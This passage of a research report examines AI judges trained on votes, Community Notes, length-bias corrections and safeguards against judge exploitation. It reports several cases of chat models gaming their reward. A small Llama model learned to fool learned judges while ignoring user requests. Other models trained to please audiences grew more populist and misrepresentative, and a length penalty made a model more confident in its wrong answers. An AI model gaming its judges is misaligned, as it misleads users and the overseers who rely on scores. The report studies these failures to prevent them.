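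Measurement errors also matter when the rates are this low. People checked 20 of GPT-4o's verdicts for each type of problem and mostly agreed with them. But 20 examples can't rule out a false-alarm rate of 1%, as high as Qwen's original rate of misrepresentation. The most convincing results are the largest changes, such as Qwen's disinformation on social media, and the consistent rise in populism.

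El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by facts such as age, education and income. Averaged over both models and both methods, populism rose by 19% and misrepresentation by 18%. Disinformation in campaign statements didn't change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell by 6%. The harm depends a good deal on which audience the model is optimised to please. Populism and exaggerated marketing may appeal to more kinds of people.

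The researchers also tested Llama's sales pitches on real people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), very close to the 55.9% it achieved with the simulated audience. Training a model to please a simulated audience can therefore help it please people too, at least with product descriptions. But people who bought the product and found that the case wasn't silicone might react differently, which is why El and Zou suggest that training on real users' feedback could reduce the problem.

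### Stronger judges can be gamed too

Liu and colleagues found that better judges are harder to exploit, but only up to a point. They treated the scores of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as correct, trained smaller Qwen models as judges to imitate those scores, and then trained three chat models to score well with those judges. The judges did not learn from engagement, so the finding is about learned judges in general.

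Some of the judges gave a score without reasoning first. The chat models trained with them eventually got almost perfect scores from their own judge, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose at first and then fell. Larger judges raised the peak and delayed the fall but did not prevent it.

When the judges reasoned before scoring, the chat models' scores from gpt-oss-120b kept rising as well, but one of the models had learned to deceive the judges. The researchers inspected about 100 responses from this model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, and found that they got high scores without doing what the user had asked.

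The same responses did well on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares answers from different models. In creative writing, the small Llama model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, which placed it above much more capable models such as Gemini 2.5. Rewriting gpt-oss-120b's instructions to warn it about the deception did not stop it from being fooled. However, the Llama model scored only 39% on the benchmark's hard prompts, and the other two chat models did less well on the benchmark. GPT-4.1 is no longer a leading model, and newer judges might do better.

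A fixed test would not have predicted any of this. On a scale where 100 is perfect, a judge that scored from a list of criteria without reasoning had an agreement of 89.7 with gpt-oss-120b, and a judge that reasoned first had 89.3. Yet chat models trained with the first judge did badly by gpt-oss-120b's standard, while those trained with the second did extremely well. There was also little warning during training. Under the reasoning judges, scores from gpt-oss-120b rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then jumped, as one would expect from extremal Goodhart.

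A second judge did not expose the deception, perhaps partly because OpenAI made both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1. Readers probably would have exposed it, since few people would upvote a story that nobody had written. But the past votes used to train a judge may not include any on such a response, in which case the judge's score for it would be unreliable.

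## Which safeguards help, and how far?

When a judge rewards something irrelevant, such as length, developers can correct for it in the training data, as LitBench's timing and length rules do. They can also correct the score itself, for example by subtracting points for every word. But a system trained to maximize the corrected score can still exploit the judge's other flaws, and the correction may increase the reward for exploiting one of them.

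### Correcting a known bias

In *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Lamparth, Fein and colleagues show how this can happen. They trained a Llama chat model with 3 billion parameters to score well with a Skywork reward model. In some runs they subtracted 4 or 8 points from the score for every 100 tokens in a response. They ran each version four times and averaged the results.

| | No penalty | 4 points per 100 tokens | 8 points per 100 tokens |
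|---|---|---|---|
| Average response length (tokens) | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average confidence the model stated | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The length penalty shortened the responses as intended, but the model also gave more wrong answers to open questions and expressed more certainty. Without the penalty, accuracy and confidence stayed close to those of the original model, so the penalty caused the change. Reward models tend to favour confident answers, and phrases like "I'm not sure, but" take up words. The researchers suspect that the penalty led the model to drop such phrases, but they didn't test this directly. The 41% figure is imprecise (confidence interval 29% to 52%), and the experiment used only one chat model and one reward model.

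The same team tested a published correction that fits a curve to a judge's scores at different lengths and subtracts it. Across five reward models, the average size of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But when the team used the corrected judges for best-of-n selection, all four of the newer reward models now favoured shorter answers among those to the same prompt, and three had a stronger length bias than before the correction. The selected answers got slightly worse for two of the five models.

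A correction for length can overshoot. Suppose a judge's scores rise by 1 point per 100 words across prompts, partly because prompts that call for long answers also tend to get good ones, but by only 0.3 points per 100 words among answers to the same prompt. Subtracting 1 point per 100 words would remove the overall correlation but penalize longer answers by 0.7 points per 100 words when selecting among answers to one prompt. A different correction, estimated from long and short answers to the same prompt, improved the selected answers for four of the five reward models and made them worse for the fifth.

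Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no test on a fixed set of texts can reliably show whether a correction worked, even if the tester knows the true quality of every text. A correction's effect depends on the responses that the system can produce. For example, penalising length lowers quality if the system's longer responses tend to be better, and raises it if they tend to be worse. A test on a fixed set of other texts gives the same result in both cases.

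They therefore recommend using the corrected judge for best-of-n selection or a short training run, then measuring quality and features the correction did not target, including at least length, confidence and flattery. None of the 30 published works they surveyed reported enough to show that a correction had removed one bias without creating another. Even the recommended test can rule out a new bias only in the features that someone thought to measure.

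### Keeping a set of expert labels

A developer also needs a measure of quality that is independent of the judge and the votes. An expert anchor set can provide one. This is a small collection of texts that experts have graded and that nobody uses to tune the judge. After each round of changes, the developer measures the judge's agreement with the votes and with the experts. If agreement with the votes keeps rising but agreement with the experts does not, the judge is probably learning the confounds, and the developer should stop tuning. In the earlier two-judge example, this check would have favoured judge A, which ranked below judge B by karma.

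*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes why the labels have to be separate. Wahi's team tuned a judge of code quality on 15 code directories until its scores exactly matched senior engineers' on 80% of them. On the full set of 54, the judge matched 51.9% of the labels. If that figure includes the original 15, the judge matched only about 41% of the other 39. However, the labels for those 39 came from a model that the team had calibrated against the engineers, so part of the drop may come from the labels.

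For later work, Wahi's team split each large enough set of cases once and hid one part, including the reasons for any failures on it, from the models that rewrote the prompts. The system raised a warning when results improved on the tuning cases but not on the hidden ones. On the largest set, results improved by 11.1 percentage points on 81 tuning cases and by 10.5 on 19 hidden cases. This is encouraging, but the gain on the hidden set amounts to only two cases.

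A useful anchor set has to be larger than that. Suppose it has 200 pairs of texts, and a new version of the judge changes its verdict on 40 of them. The margin of error on the change in accuracy is then about six points, so a small fall between two versions could be due to chance. A trend over several versions is better evidence. Using the set to decide when to stop also fits the judge slightly to it, so the developer should measure final accuracy on a second set, opened only once.

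A developer can start building the set by sampling texts from the place where the judge will be used, across different topics and levels of popularity. The set should also include texts that a system has produced to score highly with the judge, because forum posts may contain none of the tricks such a system learns. The experts need a written question about the target quality, and they shouldn't see the votes, the author's name or the judge's score. Two or more experts should independently grade at least some of the same texts before any discussion.

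Disagreement among experts limits what the set can show. Suppose every pair has a better text and each expert independently picks it 80% of the time. Two experts will then agree on 68% of pairs (0.8² + 0.2²), and a perfect judge will agree with a single expert on only 80%. If a judge is right with probability a and the label is right with probability p, they agree with probability

ap + (1 − a)(1 − p)

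Each point of real improvement in the judge's accuracy therefore raises measured agreement by only 2p − 1 points. Taking the majority verdict of several experts makes the labels more accurate.

| Experts per pair | Labels that are right | Measured effect of a 5-point improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 3.0 points |
| 3 | 90% | 4.0 points |
| 5 | 94% | 4.4 points |

If the experts can make only a fixed number of judgments, it is usually better to use most of them on new pairs. The improvement would be easier to detect with one label each on three times as many pairs than with three labels on every pair. Some pairs still need repeated labels to measure how much the experts disagree.

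This calculation treats disagreement as error, but two good editors may value different things. A majority verdict would hide that difference, so the developer should also report the judge's agreement with each expert. Dropping every disputed text makes the judge look better because only easy cases remain.

The measure of agreement matters too. In an early version of Wahi's system, an automated rewrite replaced the scoring rubric with a placeholder. The judge's output became unreadable, so the software silently recorded 3 out of 5 for every text. Because most human scores were near the middle, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system chose the broken prompt. A correlation or pairwise test would have exposed the problem, since a judge that gives every text the same score can't rank them. Wahi now uses fixed checks that reject broken output even if a model approves the change.

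### Ratings that bridge a divide

Developers can also look for a crowd signal with fewer biases. Community Notes, a system on X, lets users propose short notes that add context to misleading posts. Other users rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The algorithm favours notes rated helpful by people who have usually disagreed about other notes, instead of simply averaging the ratings.

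Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the core formula:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is raters' overall tendency to call notes helpful, and i_u is how generous this user is. The user's viewpoint is f_u, and f_n is how strongly the note appeals to one side. The note's helpfulness score is i_n. The algorithm estimates all these terms from past ratings, without asking anyone about their politics. On X, though, the viewpoint factor closely follows the left-right divide.

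Suppose μ is 0.4, every user is equally generous (i_u = 0), and viewpoints are −1 on the left and +1 on the right. Ninety left-wing and 10 right-wing users rate two notes.

| Note | Average rating, left | Average rating, right | Average of all 100 | f_n | Helpfulness score (i_n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.92 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| Bridging | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.4 |

For the partisan note, the formula gives 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 1.0 for raters on the left and 0.4 + 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.2 for raters on the right. An ordinary average would favour this note because most raters are on the left. The bridging score favours the other note because f_n absorbs the part of a note's support that depends on viewpoint.

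Bridging doesn't remove a bias that both sides share. If everyone likes confident writing, confident notes will get a higher i_n whether or not they are accurate. The score also depends on exposure, because the algorithm pulls it towards zero when a note has few ratings.

In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) compared 1,614 notes that their AI system posted on X over three months with 1,332 notes by people on the same posts. Of the AI notes, 13% reached helpful status, compared with 18% of the human notes. Li and Bakker found that a fair comparison was difficult because X let AI systems write only after enough users had flagged a post, so the AI notes usually came later and got fewer ratings, with a median of 22 compared with 51.

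The individual ratings, by contrast, favoured the AI notes. Raters near the political centre scored them about 0.10 higher than human notes on a scale from 0 to 1. When Li and Bakker used only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the average helpfulness score was 0.21 for AI notes and 0.18 for human notes. Raters more often said that an AI note wasn't needed, sometimes because it had corrected a joke, but they also more often praised the AI notes' sources and neutral language. They marked AI and human notes as incorrect about equally often, so the AI notes' broad approval reflected sourcing and tone, with no sign that raters thought them more accurate.

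Using this signal elsewhere requires a record of how each person voted on many texts. Public Reddit data includes only vote totals, so a bridging version of LitBench would need Reddit's cooperation. The method also requires a stable division among voters that is worth bridging, and a story that pleases everyone isn't necessarily better than one a minority loves.

### Training note writers on these ratings

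Li and colleagues proposed training AI note writers on such ratings and called the method reinforcement learning from community feedback. A judge would predict how different types of users would rate a note and combine the predictions into an expected i_n, which would serve as the reward. (Tong and colleagues use the same name for training on citations, which involves no bridging.)

They also warned that a model might learn to write persuasive but inaccurate notes, which they call "helpfulness hacking", or settle on a bland style that offends nobody. They suggested rewarding some novelty in addition to the predicted score. Their other warning was that AI systems could produce more notes than volunteers can rate. In the proposal, only people rate notes, so an AI writer's success still depends on human judgment.

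X has since put a version of this into practice. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by X's own team, describes an AI writer built on the company's Grok models and trained on what people had previously found helpful. A judge trained on Community Notes data predicts whether each draft will succeed and blocks weak ones. Another model uses the first ratings to find and delete notes that are unlikely to reach helpful status. In June 2026, the system wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that reached helpful status, while using 22% of the ratings.

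These figures show that training on ratings, combined with careful selection, can produce notes that people rate well. They don't show that the notes are accurate, because Miller and colleagues measured success by ratings. The paper cites a 2024 study which found that 97% of sampled notes about COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate, but it predates X's AI writers and covers only one subject.

X also gives AI writers a strong incentive to win approval. Their daily limit depends on the share of their notes rated helpful minus the share rated unhelpful. At 10% a writer can post 50 notes a day, and at 20% it can post 500. Human writers average about 1.4% on this measure. The incentive can affect which posts get a note as well as what the notes contain, because a writer can improve its result by avoiding posts where a note is unlikely to succeed. In the largest group of posts, X's system considered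 only the 17% that looked most promising. The full group included 73% of the posts on which people wrote successful notes, but the selected posts included only 56%.

An evaluator can reduce the risk of rewarding style alone by checking evidence separately. *Better with Experience* (2026) does this for notes on health posts. A model first checks whether the evidence is relevant, then whether the note represents it correctly, and then whether the style is helpful. A well-written note with a misleading source should fail before the model judges its style. However, the same kind of model does all the checking, so it could miss errors that an expert would find.

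Human feedback can improve notes, but there is often too little of it. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) covers 19,146 versions of notes that an AI drafted and revised in response to users' suggestions. Helpfulness scores generally rose with revision, but these notes reached helpful status less often than notes by people or AI systems alone. The researchers identify a shortage of ratings as a major reason. A small forum would face the same problem, because it would need enough active voters on each side.

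### Limiting the pressure

If some bias remains, a developer can reduce how hard the system optimises for the judge. One way is to combine engagement with separate judges of other qualities, as Meta did with helpfulness and safety. But in a weighted sum, a large gain on one score can offset a loss on another. If engagement has a weight of 0.3 and helpfulness 0.7, losing 1 point of helpfulness raises the total whenever it brings more than about 2.3 points of engagement. A developer can avoid this trade-off by having the system first reject responses that fail a minimum standard of accuracy or safety, then use engagement only to choose among the rest. The system could still exploit flaws in the accuracy and safety judges.

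Developers also commonly penalise a model for drifting from its starting point. The training goal becomes the average score minus β times a measure of how much the model's responses have changed. At the ideal solution, the probability of a response y is proportional to

starting probability × e^(score/β)

Suppose two responses are equally likely at first and the judge scores one a point higher. The higher-scoring response ends up with a probability of 55% when β is 5, 73% when β is 1, and more than 99% when β is 0.2.

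This penalty limits how far the model moves, whether the change is good or bad. Meta's models were trained with such a penalty and still learned to say goodbye too often. The run that produced overconfidence also had one, with β at 0.02. A larger β might have helped, but it would also have slowed any useful learning, and Lamparth and colleagues didn't vary it. The effect of β also depends on the scale of the judge's scores. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β but leaves the judge's pairwise accuracy unchanged. Two judges with the same test accuracy can therefore change the model by very different amounts, and correcting a judge's bias can accidentally change the scale of its scores.

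The simplest safeguard in best-of-n selection is a smaller n. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 4 candidates averages about 1.0 standard deviation above the mean, the best of 16 about 1.8 and the best of 64 about 2.3. Most of the gain comes from the first few candidates, but each extra one raises the chance of including a rare text that the judge greatly overrates. To choose n, a developer can ask experts to compare the winners at several values of n and stop increasing it when the experts no longer see an improvement.

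Wahi's automated prompt-tuning system caps the number of edits and examples that each round can add, and it reverses changes that lower the pass rate. Over roughly 50 rounds, his team recorded 13 rejections or reversals, including one of a change that had cut a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. The team didn't compare these results with a run without the checks, so it isn't clear how much the checks improved the final prompts.

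### When people manipulate the votes

Once votes become training data, a false vote can lead the judge to favour similar texts, including ones on other sites. This gives advertisers, political groups and authors a new reason to manipulate votes.

Under LitBench's published rules, a few false votes could create a false label. If two stories for the same prompt had 10 votes each, four false votes for the later one would make the count 14 to 10, enough to pass both the vote-gap filter and the timing rule. An attacker could create 200 such pairs with at most 800 false votes. If balancing for length removed none of them, they would make up less than 0.5% of LitBench's training set and might hardly affect the trained judge's overall accuracy. But if all 200 winning stories contained a phrase that appears in only 50 genuine pairs, most of the judge's evidence about that phrase would be false. There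 is no evidence that anyone has done this to LitBench.

Bridging makes it harder to promote a text with false votes, because the votes have to come from accounts that seem to hold different views, but it may make blocking a text easier. In the earlier example, suppose the right-wing users, who are only a tenth of the crowd, agree to rate the bridging note as badly as the partisan one. Their average rating of the note falls from 0.8 to 0.2, and its helpfulness score falls from 0.4 to 0.1. Truong and colleagues (2025), cited by De and colleagues, found that biased raters can manipulate Community Notes.

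Developers can make manipulation harder by giving less weight to new accounts, looking for groups that often vote together, and limiting how many pairs can come from one author. They can also train on votes cast before anyone knew they would be used for training. But these older votes may still contain ordinary vote trading, and they gradually go out of date.

### What a report on a judge should disclose

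Readers can't assess these safeguards unless the developer says how the judge was made. In *LLJ Cards*, Chehbouni and colleagues set out 45 questions for people who use LLM judges. Among other things, they ask whether the data was first collected for another purpose, which models and prompts the user tried, and what made the user stop tuning. For a judge trained or chosen by engagement, a useful report would include:

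- **The signal:** who voted and when, whether they could see the score, how the developer filtered the votes, and any known attempts at manipulation.
- **The question:** the full prompt, and whether it asks about quality or predicts the audience's response.
- **The search:** the results for every model and prompt tried, including the losers.
- **The experts:** how many texts they graded, how they were chosen, what they were asked and how often they agreed.
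- **The results:** agreement with votes and with experts on texts that played no part in tuning, both overall and among similar texts.
- **The behaviour under pressure:** what happened to quality, length, confidence and flattery when a system optimised for the judge, with the number of candidates or the value of β.

Agreement between experts is easier to interpret after allowing for chance. Cohen's kappa does this by dividing the agreement above chance by the largest possible agreement above chance. If two experts agree on 68% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.18/0.50, or 0.36. De and colleagues report kappas of 0.88 to 0.98 between two people who sorted users' suggestions into categories, and 0.61 to 0.91 between those people and the model that sorted the rest. Sorting suggestions is easier than judging quality, so a lower kappa for an expert anchor set wouldn't necessarily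 mean the experts were careless.

Lamparth and colleagues also recommend testing a corrected judge with at least two starting models and reporting the spread of its scores before and after the correction. Chehbouni and colleagues ask for the model's version and access date, and for plans to maintain or retire an evaluation that will stay in use. Such plans matter for a judge based on votes because a forum's members and tastes change, so its developer should say when they will next check it against new votes and new expert grades.
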